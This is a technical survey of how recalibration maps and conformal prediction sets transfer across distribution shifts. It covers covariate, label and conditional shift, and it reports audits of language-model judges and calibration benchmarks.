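# Transfer of Confidence Recalibration and Coverage Guarantees Across Domains

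## Calibrated confidence, recalibration and coverage guarantees

Many machine learning systems give each answer a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is correct. Raw scores are often too high or too low, and recalibration corrects them after training. A developer collects examples with known answers, compares the scores with the outcomes, and fits a function, called the recalibration map, that turns raw scores into corrected ones. Conformal prediction also uses examples with known answers, but to build sets of candidate answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Coverage is the probability that a set contains the right answer.

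Both methods depend on where the labelled examples come from. The source is the distribution a developer fits the correction on, and the target is the distribution the corrected system is used on. A company might fit a recalibration map on trivia questions and use it for legal ones, where answers with a corrected score of 0.9 could be right only 60% of the time. Such an error matters when a score triggers an action, for instance when software accepts every answer scored above 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. The problem of transfer is how far such corrections carry over from source to target, and how to adapt them when they do not.

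### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. For an answer Ŷ with confidence P̂ and a correct answer Y, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

So 80% of a calibrated system's answers with confidence 0.8 are right. The probability on the left is taken over a distribution of questions and correct answers, so the same system can be calibrated on one distribution but not on another. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution". Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, likewise treat calibration as specific to a distribution, not intrinsic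 to the grader.

Suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if it gets 70% of them right. If it gets only 40% right on another set, every score there is 30 percentage points too high, even though the system has not changed. A constant score is also useless for telling a good answer from a bad one, even when it is perfectly calibrated.

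### Measures of calibration and of ranking

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin b by its number of predictions n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

The Brier score and log loss work on single predictions. With confidence p_i, and outcome y_i equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are

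Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at confidence 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.36 and a log loss of 0.92, while one at 0.99 receives 0.98 and 4.61. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Such scores also reflect qualities other than calibration, since they decompose into several parts, one of which is calibration error (*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, 2019).

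AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which a model's forecasts were poorly calibrated but still gave some indication of which problems it would solve. The language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. It stated a probability for each problem before attempting them all. Of the 87 problems that an audit found valid, the model solved 9, a rate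 of 0.103, compared with a mean stated probability of 0.617. In the lowest band, from 0.50 to 0.59, the 42 problems had a mean forecast of 0.525 and a success rate of 0.048. ECE over the five bands was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would result from forecasting 0.5 on every problem. Yet AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes and some shared a proof strategy, but the model was clearly overconfident.

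Ranking can remain good despite such errors because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(s) > g(s′) exactly when s > s′, so applying g to every score preserves the order of each pair of correct and wrong answers, including ties, and leaves AUROC unchanged. For example, squaring or halving every score has no effect on AUROC but can ruin calibration. Good ranking on a new domain is therefore no evidence of good calibration there, and no strictly increasing map can improve a poor ranking.

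Estimates of ECE can be far too low, which affects every comparison of published figures. True ECE compares confidence with accuracy at each exact score, but the estimate averages over bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) construct a score that barely varies around 0.5 but whose exact value reveals whether the label is 0 or 1. Its true ECE is 0.5, but its ECE over two bins is close to zero. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) explain that a low true ECE guarantees good decisions when they are made by applying a threshold to the score, but that nobody can reliably estimate true ECE from finite data when scores are continuous. Afrin and Shihab therefore use Brier score and log loss as their main outcomes and treat ECE as secondary.

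### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, but a language model outputs one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so estimating confidence in an answer takes a further step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) group methods for this step by the access they need to the model. Some use only its text, while others use its probabilities or internal states.

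*Token probabilities* work best when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split its probability.

*Stated confidence* is the number a model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence in an answer. Obtaining it requires no access to the model's internals, but the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

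*Agreement among samples* is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question in more than 650 evaluations. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered immediately. Models trained further by reinforcement learning or on human preferences were often overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling requires more computation than the alternatives.

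*A trained estimator* is a separate small model that predicts correctness, often from the language model's internal activations. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained one for an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. It ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758) but had about half the calibration error (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). Such an estimator learns from labelled examples, so it has a source distribution even before recalibration.

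### Recalibration maps

The standard maps work on the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), and return to a probability through the inverse function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope and a shift:

g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b).

Temperature scaling keeps only the slope and writes it as 1/T:

g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T).

A confidence of 0.90 has a logit of log 9, or 2.197. Dividing it by T = 2 gives 1.099, and σ(1.099) = 0.75. Halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. The same T turns 0.99 into 0.91 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

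For a classifier with many classes, temperature scaling divides all the logits (the raw outputs from which the softmax function computes probabilities) by T. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But the order of confidence *between* questions can change, because the softmax depends on all the alternatives. For example, two questions might have answer probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). At T = 0.5 their top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now has the higher confidence. The invariance of AUROC therefore holds for maps on a single score, but only approximately for temperature scaling on all the logits.

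A developer fits T by choosing the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that this loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum if the model gets at least one of those examples wrong. If the model gets them all right, the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. On a small calibration set, a model can get every example right by luck, and recalibration then makes its overconfidence worse.

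Isotonic regression is a nonparametric method that fits the nondecreasing step function with the smallest squared error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as binning with bin edges learned from the data. If three equally large groups of answers, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the fit merges the last two and assigns both a confidence of 0.45. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Isotonic regression can fit calibration curves that Platt scaling cannot, but it generally needs more data.

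Simple maps did well in the tests that made them popular. For a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, a version of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%. The paper states that all these results assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

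A recalibration map can fail even on the distribution it was fitted to if its functional form cannot make the needed correction. In the experiment by Khaitan and colleagues, all 87 forecasts were at least 0.5, but the success rate was 0.103. Temperature scaling cannot move a forecast across 0.5, and even an infinite T would only bring them all to 0.5. Platt scaling could lower them further because it also shifts the scores. With a = 1 and b = −2.64, it would turn the mean forecast of 0.617 into 0.103. But that value of b reflects how hard these conjectures were, and an easier list would need a different one.

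### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction ranks candidate answers by the score, without correcting it, and uses labelled examples to set the cutoff. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the common "split" version for practitioners. In this version, the developer keeps n labelled calibration examples apart from the training data and chooses an error rate α. The procedure has four steps.

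1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when answer y fits input x badly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each calibration example.
3. Sort these n scores and take as threshold q the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

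With 99 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a question with answer probabilities 0.70, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04, the set contains the first two answers. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the calculation gives a position beyond the largest score, and only the set of all answers keeps the guarantee.

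The proof ranks the score of the new example's correct answer among 100 scores, the other 99 being the calibration scores. It assumes the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof uses exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely. If the new example comes from a harder domain, its score tends to rank high and coverage drops below 90%. Weighted conformal prediction corrects the rank argument for some kinds of shift.

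The guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs and over draws of the calibration examples. For example, sets that cover 100% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones reach 90% coverage when the two kinds are equally common. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score from step 1 tends to produce this pattern, covering hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. If the share of hard questions then rises from 50% to 80%, coverage falls to 84%, even though the model performs as before on each kind.

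On the source distribution, the two methods offer assurances of very different strength. A recalibrated probability is only as accurate as the fitted map. For plain binning with K fixed bins and n examples, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected ECE after correction is at most √(K/2n), which is about 0.07 for 10 bins and 1,000 examples. They also prove that no one-to-one map, including temperature scaling, can have such a guarantee for continuous scores without further assumptions. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated no matter how much data is used to fit it.

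A conformal set keeps its coverage even when the model is poor, but a poor model makes the set larger. If the nonconformity scores were pure noise, a 90% set for a four-option question would hold 3.6 options on average, which is valid but nearly useless. The set also gives no probability for any single answer in it, and a user deciding whether to act on that answer needs one.

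## Which distribution shifts break a recalibration map

A recalibration map has only the score to work with. Given enough source data, a flexible map turns each score into the share of source answers with that score that were correct. Let S be the score, and let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that E[Y | S = s] is the accuracy of answers scored s. If a map is calibrated on the source and gives different scores different outputs, it stays calibrated on the target exactly when

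E_target[Y | S = s] = E_source[Y | S = s], for every score s that occurs in the target.

If a map merges several scores, as isotonic regression can, accuracy has to match only for each merged group as a whole.

A recalibration map can keep working when the mix of scores changes, as long as accuracy at each score stays the same. Suppose answers scored 0.9 become rarer and answers scored 0.7 become more common, while 90% of the first group and 70% of the second are still right. Overall accuracy falls, but the map still works. The expected calibration error (ECE) of an imperfect map can change, though, because ECE weights the error at each score by how often that score occurs.

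Researchers usually classify shifts by what happens to the input X and the label Y, without reference to the score. In recalibration, X is everything available about an answer, such as the question and the model's reply, and Y is whether the answer is correct.

- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes, but P(Y | X) stays the same.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes, but P(X | Y) stays the same.
- *Conditional shift*: P(Y | X) changes.

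Label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too, but in a regular way that depends only on the label frequencies, whereas conditional shift in general need not follow any regular pattern.

### Covariate shift

Suppose a model gives some history and chemistry questions a score of 0.80, and gets 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions right. In an even mix of these questions, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, so the score is calibrated. If the mix in the target domain is 10% history and 90% chemistry, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. The model's accuracy on each type is the same as before, so P(Y | X) has not changed, but the score of 0.80 is now 8 percentage points too high.

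The accuracy at a score is an average over all the inputs that share it:

E[Y | S = s] = Σ_x P(X = x | S = s) · P(Y = 1 | X = x).

Covariate shift leaves the second factor unchanged but can change the first. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that under covariate shift, the accuracy at each score carries over if and only if this average is the same in both domains. This condition is weaker than requiring the input distribution to stay the same. In their example, the input is a single number x, centred on −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The score and the chance of a positive label depend on the size of x but not its sign. A score of 0.75 comes from x = 1 or x = −1, and half the labels are positive in either case, so the accuracy at that score stays the same even though positive values of x are more common in the target. The score is badly calibrated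 in both domains, but mapping 0.75 to 0.50 works equally well in both.

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle", since the true probability of a label given the input stays the same. This is right for a classifier that outputs that true probability. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that such a classifier remains calibrated if the target contains no inputs from outside the source. But the theorem requires the score to be right for every input, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. In the history and chemistry example, the score is calibrated on the source but wrong for every question.

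In the example, accuracy at a score of 0.80 stays between 0.70 and 0.90 however the mix of question types changes. More generally, if a map was correct on the source, its error at a given score under covariate shift can be no larger than the range of accuracy among inputs with that score. This limit no longer holds if the target includes a question type absent from the source. If the source includes every question type in the target, reweighting the source examples to match the target mix can in principle repair the map.

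Small covariate shifts can be hard to detect from a fitted map. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compares six models on French inputs and on versions with light or heavy surface edits. Accuracy on the edited inputs was close to accuracy on the originals at confidence between 0.8 and 1.0, but differed more in some lower bins. The overall ECE sometimes changed only slightly, and temperatures fitted separately to the three versions were similar. A single temperature summarizes the whole range of scores, so it can stay the same while accuracy changes at particular scores.

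### Label shift and the odds correction

Under label shift the needed correction has an exact formula. Write π for the base rate of correct answers. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, gives

P(Y = 1 | S = s) / P(Y = 0 | S = s) = [P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)] × π / (1 − π).

The score is a function of the input, so if P(X | Y) stays the same, the ratio in square brackets does too. Only the last factor changes, and therefore

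target odds = source odds × [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)].

Suppose the base rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its odds fall from 4 to 1, so the odds of every calibrated score must be divided by 4. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 1, giving a corrected score of 0.50. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, which become 4.75, giving 0.83. Under label shift, any change in the base rate therefore breaks the condition for transfer, except at scores of exactly 0 or 1. Even the best possible classifier needs the correction, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates with two classes that are equally common in the source but split 20 to 80 in the target.

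On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, here −log 4 ≈ −1.39. Platt scaling can make this change, but temperature scaling cannot because it has no shift parameter. The correction also preserves the order of the scores, and AUROC is the same in source and target under label shift.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to medical scores. Developers often train the models behind these scores on data with a more even balance of sick and healthy patients than doctors see in practice. The target base rate may be known in such cases. Similarly, lenders often have an estimate of how many borrowers will default long before they learn which ones.

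A known base rate determines the correction only if the type of shift is also known. Suppose half the source answers have a score of 0.9 and half 0.7, and both scores are calibrated, so the base rate is 0.8. On the target, the base rate is 0.5 and 40.6% of answers have the higher score. The odds correction turns 0.9 into 0.69 and 0.7 into 0.37, while multiplying both scores by 0.64 gives 0.58 and 0.45. Both pairs average 0.5 over the target answers, so both fit the known base rate, but only the odds correction is right under label shift. Tasche therefore calls recalibration to a known base rate a problem without a unique solution.

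### Estimating the correction without target labels

Under label shift, we can estimate an unknown target base rate from unlabelled scores. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between correcting the scores and updating the base rate estimate.

1. Start with the source base rate.
2. Correct each target score with the odds formula, using the current estimate of the target base rate.
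3. Take the mean of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and go back to step 2 until it stops changing.

In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the estimate starts at 0.8, moves to 0.781 and then 0.762, and eventually settles at the true value of 0.5. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) notes that the method's inventors proposed it in 2002 for recalibration, though it has since become popular for estimating class frequencies.

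Besides label shift, EM assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the source and that no class's score distribution is a mixture of the others. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate converges to the truth under these conditions. When the only classes are correct and wrong answers, the second condition requires the two classes to have different score distributions, because otherwise a change in the base rate would not affect the scores. With more classes, the whole vector of probabilities must be calibrated, and checking each class separately is not enough. The paper also gives an example in which the error of the estimate grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. EM therefore cannot correct for poor source calibration, and developers have to recalibrate on the source first.

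Even when the premises hold, the scores may carry little information about the base rate. In the example above, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, but the share of answers scored 0.9 fell only from 50% to 40.6%. An error in estimating that share therefore produces an error about three times as large in the estimated base rate. The standard error of the estimated base rate is about 0.39 with 16 unlabelled target answers, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.05 with 1,000.

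Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate the target calibration error itself and choose a temperature that minimizes it. They first estimate a weight for each class, which is its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Then, for each class and each bin of scores, they calculate

target frequency of the class in the bin = class weight × (share of source examples that are in the bin and in the class) / (share of target examples in the bin).

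Only the numerator requires labels, and those come from the source. In the running example, correct answers have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Correct answers with a score of 0.9 make up 45% of source answers, and 40.6% of all target answers have that score. The formula gives 0.625 × 0.45 / 0.406 = 0.69, which matches the odds correction.

LaSCal needs accurate weights, a fixed P(X | Y) and a target without new classes. It does not need a calibrated classifier, because some methods of estimating the weights work without one. In tests on data with a constructed label shift, it reduced the average calibration error on Amazon reviews to 3.4, from 6.1 after ordinary temperature scaling on the source. EM combined with source calibration did slightly better, at 3.1. These figures are root-mean-square-type errors, multiplied by 100 and summed over classes. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class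 frequencies, LaSCal reduced the error from 28.5 to 5.9, by far the largest reduction in the study.

That last result calls for some caution because, as Popordanoska and colleagues remark, the fitted temperatures on CIFAR-100 were considerably higher than those of related methods. Higher temperatures move predictions toward equal probabilities for all classes. The target had 100 equally common classes, so giving every class a probability of 0.01 for every image would be perfectly calibrated by this measure but would not distinguish one image from another. LaSCal also relies on temperature scaling, which cannot add the separate constant to each class's logit that an exact label-shift correction requires. Its estimates of calibration error were least accurate with 1,000 examples, and the paper gives about 4,000 as sufficient.

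### Conditional shift and the limits of unlabelled data

If P(Y | X) can change freely, a map can fail completely without any change in accuracy or in the scores. Afrin and Shihab construct a calibrated source in which half the answers have a score of 1/4 and half have a score of 3/4, so accuracy is 1/2. Target A is identical to the source. Target B has the same scores, but 3/4 of the answers scored 1/4 are correct, and only 1/4 of the answers scored 3/4 are correct. Accuracy is 1/2 on both targets, as on the source, but the calibration error of the unchanged scores is 0 on target A and 1/2 on target B.

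A gap in accuracy can still prove that a map has failed. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the calibration error is at least the difference between the accuracy π and the mean corrected score μ. From this, Afrin and Shihab derive a lower bound for a map whose mean output matches accuracy on the source:

target calibration error ≥ |π_target − π_source| − |μ_target − μ_source|,

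or zero if the right-hand side is negative. A fall in accuracy is thus evidence of failure only to the extent that the mean score has not moved with it. In the label-shift example, accuracy fell by 0.30 and the mean score by 0.02, so the error is at least 0.28. That is also its exact value, because both scores were too high. For target B the bound is zero and the true error is 1/2. Estimating π_target also takes target labels, so the bound is not a label-free test.

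Without labels or assumptions, no method can guarantee a repair. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a target in which all inputs are identical. In one world 1/4 of the answers are correct, and in another 3/4 are. The unlabelled data are the same in both worlds, so any procedure must output the same probability q in both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in the first world and |q − 3/4| in the second. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, at least one of these errors is 1/4 or more. The best choice, q = 1/2, has an error of exactly 1/4 in both worlds.

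Even if a developer knows that the shift is either covariate or label shift, the right correction depends on which one occurred, and unlabelled scores may not show this. In the earlier example, the share of answers scored 0.9 fell from 50% to 40.6% in the target, and either shift could produce the same unlabelled scores. If it is label shift, accuracy is 0.50 and a score of 0.9 should become 0.69. If it is covariate shift and each score is the true probability for its input, accuracy is 0.78 and no score needs correcting.

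*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this result. An arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be estimated without target labels if and only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine a unique P(Y | X) on the target. Moreo shows that estimating accuracy, estimating class frequencies and calibrating under shift are equivalent problems, in that a perfect solution to one yields solutions to the others. Similarly, according to *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026), prediction sets that guarantee coverage without target labels or structural assumptions must be essentially uninformative in the worst case. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives covariate shift and label shift as examples of assumptions strong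 enough to avoid this limit.

### Which shifts occur in practice

Unlabelled data cannot determine the type of shift, so identifying it requires knowledge of how the data arise, such as the causal direction. If inputs cause labels, a change in the distribution of inputs should leave P(Y | X) unchanged, which is covariate shift. If labels cause inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, a change in the distribution of labels should leave P(X | Y) unchanged, which is label shift.

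Van Amsterdam applies this to medicine. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, so calibration should be stable between clinics while AUROC varies. Diagnosis usually predicts a cause from its effects, so AUROC should be stable while calibration varies. In 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data contained no measure of calibration, so the study did not test the theory's predictions about calibration, which matter most for recalibration. The theory also does not cover confounded cases, where a third variable drives both input and label. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so if smoking rates change, P(Y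 | X) and P(X | Y) can both change.

For language tasks, the causal direction depends on how people collected the data. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) classifies summarization as causal, because the article exists before the summary, and review sentiment as anticausal, because the writer's opinion comes before the text. Question answering can be either. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about a given passage, so the answer came first. For Natural Questions, annotators found answers to existing search queries.

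This classification helps with a sentiment classifier's class probabilities, but less with a language model's confidence. For a language model's confidence, the label is whether the model's answer is correct, which is determined after both the question and the reply, on SQuAD as much as on Natural Questions. The causal argument therefore favours covariate shift if the standard for a correct answer stays the same. Covariate shift can still break a map, as in the history and chemistry example, so causal direction is more useful for choosing a repair than for judging whether a map needs one.

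A change of users can also cause conditional shift. The correct answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. P(Y | X) therefore changes between these populations unless the prompt states the user's country, in which case the shift is in the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of conditional shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, and describes input shifts as dominant in vision and language. But text can also have missing variables. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a model reduces text to a numerical representation and may lose information that a human reader would notice. A covariate shift in the full text can then be a conditional shift in the representation, and a method that reweights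 examples by that representation will not correct for it.

Some measured changes do not fit label shift. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a small language model that picks out names in financial text, using agreement among repeated samples as confidence. On news and tweets, which differed from its training domain, confidence matched accuracy well at low and middle levels, but accuracy fell in the highest-confidence bin, where the samples could agree on a wrong answer. Label shift alone cannot cause this drop, because it preserves the order of accuracies across scores. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a method that used token probabilities had a low ECE on its original data but did worse than the raw probabilities when applied to a different mathematics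 domain. EM made the scores worse on average in Afrin and Shihab's experiments on eight language tasks, but it had only 16 unlabelled answers per target, too few to tell whether the label-shift assumption was wrong or the estimate was noisy.

For distant subjects, the usual way of distinguishing covariate from conditional shift can fail. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of conditional shift is undefined when some target inputs never occur in the source, because there is no source value of P(Y | X) to compare with. They propose pairing source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing the labels within each pair. This gives a defined value, but one that depends on the chosen measure of distance. The problem is relevant to language tasks in practice, because a simple classifier in Afrin and Shihab's study could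 separate source from target questions almost perfectly by their wording. Scores from different subjects overlap far more than the questions do, so a developer can still compare accuracy at each score directly, but only with labelled answers from the target.

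## How far recalibration transfers between tasks in tests

Early tests of transfer used image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted a temperature on clean images and then measured ECE on corrupted ones, using 16 types of distortion at five intensities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but a quarter of the corrupted versions still had an ECE of 0.180 or more, and the error grew with the intensity. On a dataset of clicks on online adverts, shifted by replacing some of the input categories with random ones, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on 11 image networks. Averaged over all distortions, ECE rose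 for two of the networks with temperature scaling and for seven with isotonic regression. They proposed fitting the recalibration map on perturbed images instead.

### An audit of language models as judges

Changing the task can be a larger shift than blurring an image, because the wording, answer format and difficulty all change together. Afrin and Shihab tested transfer between eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization and code generation. A small language model answered 40 questions from each task. Other models acted as judges, and each received the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, then scored that answer's correctness from 0 to 1.

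Afrin and Shihab fitted the maps on 24 of a task's 40 answers when it was the source and tested them on the same 24 when it was the target, keeping the other 16 as a small sample of target data. The eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs of source and target for each judge. Of the 1,176 transfers in total, 448 come from eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 224 from four judges with 7 to 9 billion, and 56 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining 448 repeat the test of the first eight judges on answers from a second small model.

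The table gives the results for the first 448 transfers. A negative change in Brier score means the map improved on the raw scores, and the last column shows the share of transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse.

| Method | Labels used | Mean change in Brier score (95% interval) | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% |
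| Platt scaling | 24 source | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 source | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 33% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 source | −0.052 (−0.153 to +0.007) | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | 24 source | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 49% |
| Temperature scaling on the seven other tasks pooled | 168 source | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 17% |
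| Temperature scaling on the target | 16 target | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% |
| Platt scaling on the target | 16 target | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 12% |

These improvements start from very poor raw scores, with a mean Brier score of 0.414, whereas giving every answer a score of 0.5 would result in 0.25. Temperature scaling fitted on the source lowered the mean to about 0.267, still worse than a constant 0.5, and fitting the temperature on the target lowered it only to 0.243. Much of the gain therefore probably came from moving extreme scores towards the middle. Temperature scaling can do this safely on almost any task because it cannot move a score across 0.5.

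Platt scaling can do more damage because its shift parameter carries the source's accuracy over to the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score, close to the source accuracy. If accuracy is 10% on the source and 80% on the target, a constant score of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.65 on the target. Differences of about this size occur between benchmarks. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 83% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, but 21% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

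Recalibration can also improve the Brier score while making decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on every task except the target and accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5. Switching from raw to recalibrated scores cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised their measure of decision loss (lower is better) from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Why reweighting and label-shift correction failed

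Importance weighting gives more influence to source examples that resemble the target. It changed nothing in the audit, which could mean that the code did not work or that the tasks did not suit the method. To find out, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores. One was a covariate shift that a single Platt curve could not fit in both domains. Estimated weights reduced the Brier score on the target from 0.324 with plain Platt scaling to 0.256, about the same as the 0.257 from the true weights. So the method worked when its assumptions held and the shift was large enough to matter. Under a milder covariate shift, weighted and plain Platt scaling were equally good.

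In an artificial label shift, the correction estimated from unlabelled scores lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true class frequencies lowered it to 0.173. In a conditional shift, where the chance of a correct answer at each score was reversed, neither plain nor weighted Platt scaling did well, and both had Brier scores of about 0.31.

On the real tasks, the weights came from a classifier that used the words in each question to distinguish source questions from target questions, with a median AUROC of 1. No source question looked much more like the target than the others, and all 24 received nearly equal weights. Their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information, was 23.9. Weighted Platt scaling was therefore almost the same as plain Platt scaling.

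This result shows that the weights had no effect, but it is weaker evidence that the tasks have nothing in common. Afrin and Shihab trained the classifier on only 24 source and 16 target questions and did not use cross-fitting, which would have tested it on questions it had not seen. With so few texts and so many possible words, a classifier can separate even similar sets. A representation based on meaning or difficulty might show overlap where word counts do not.

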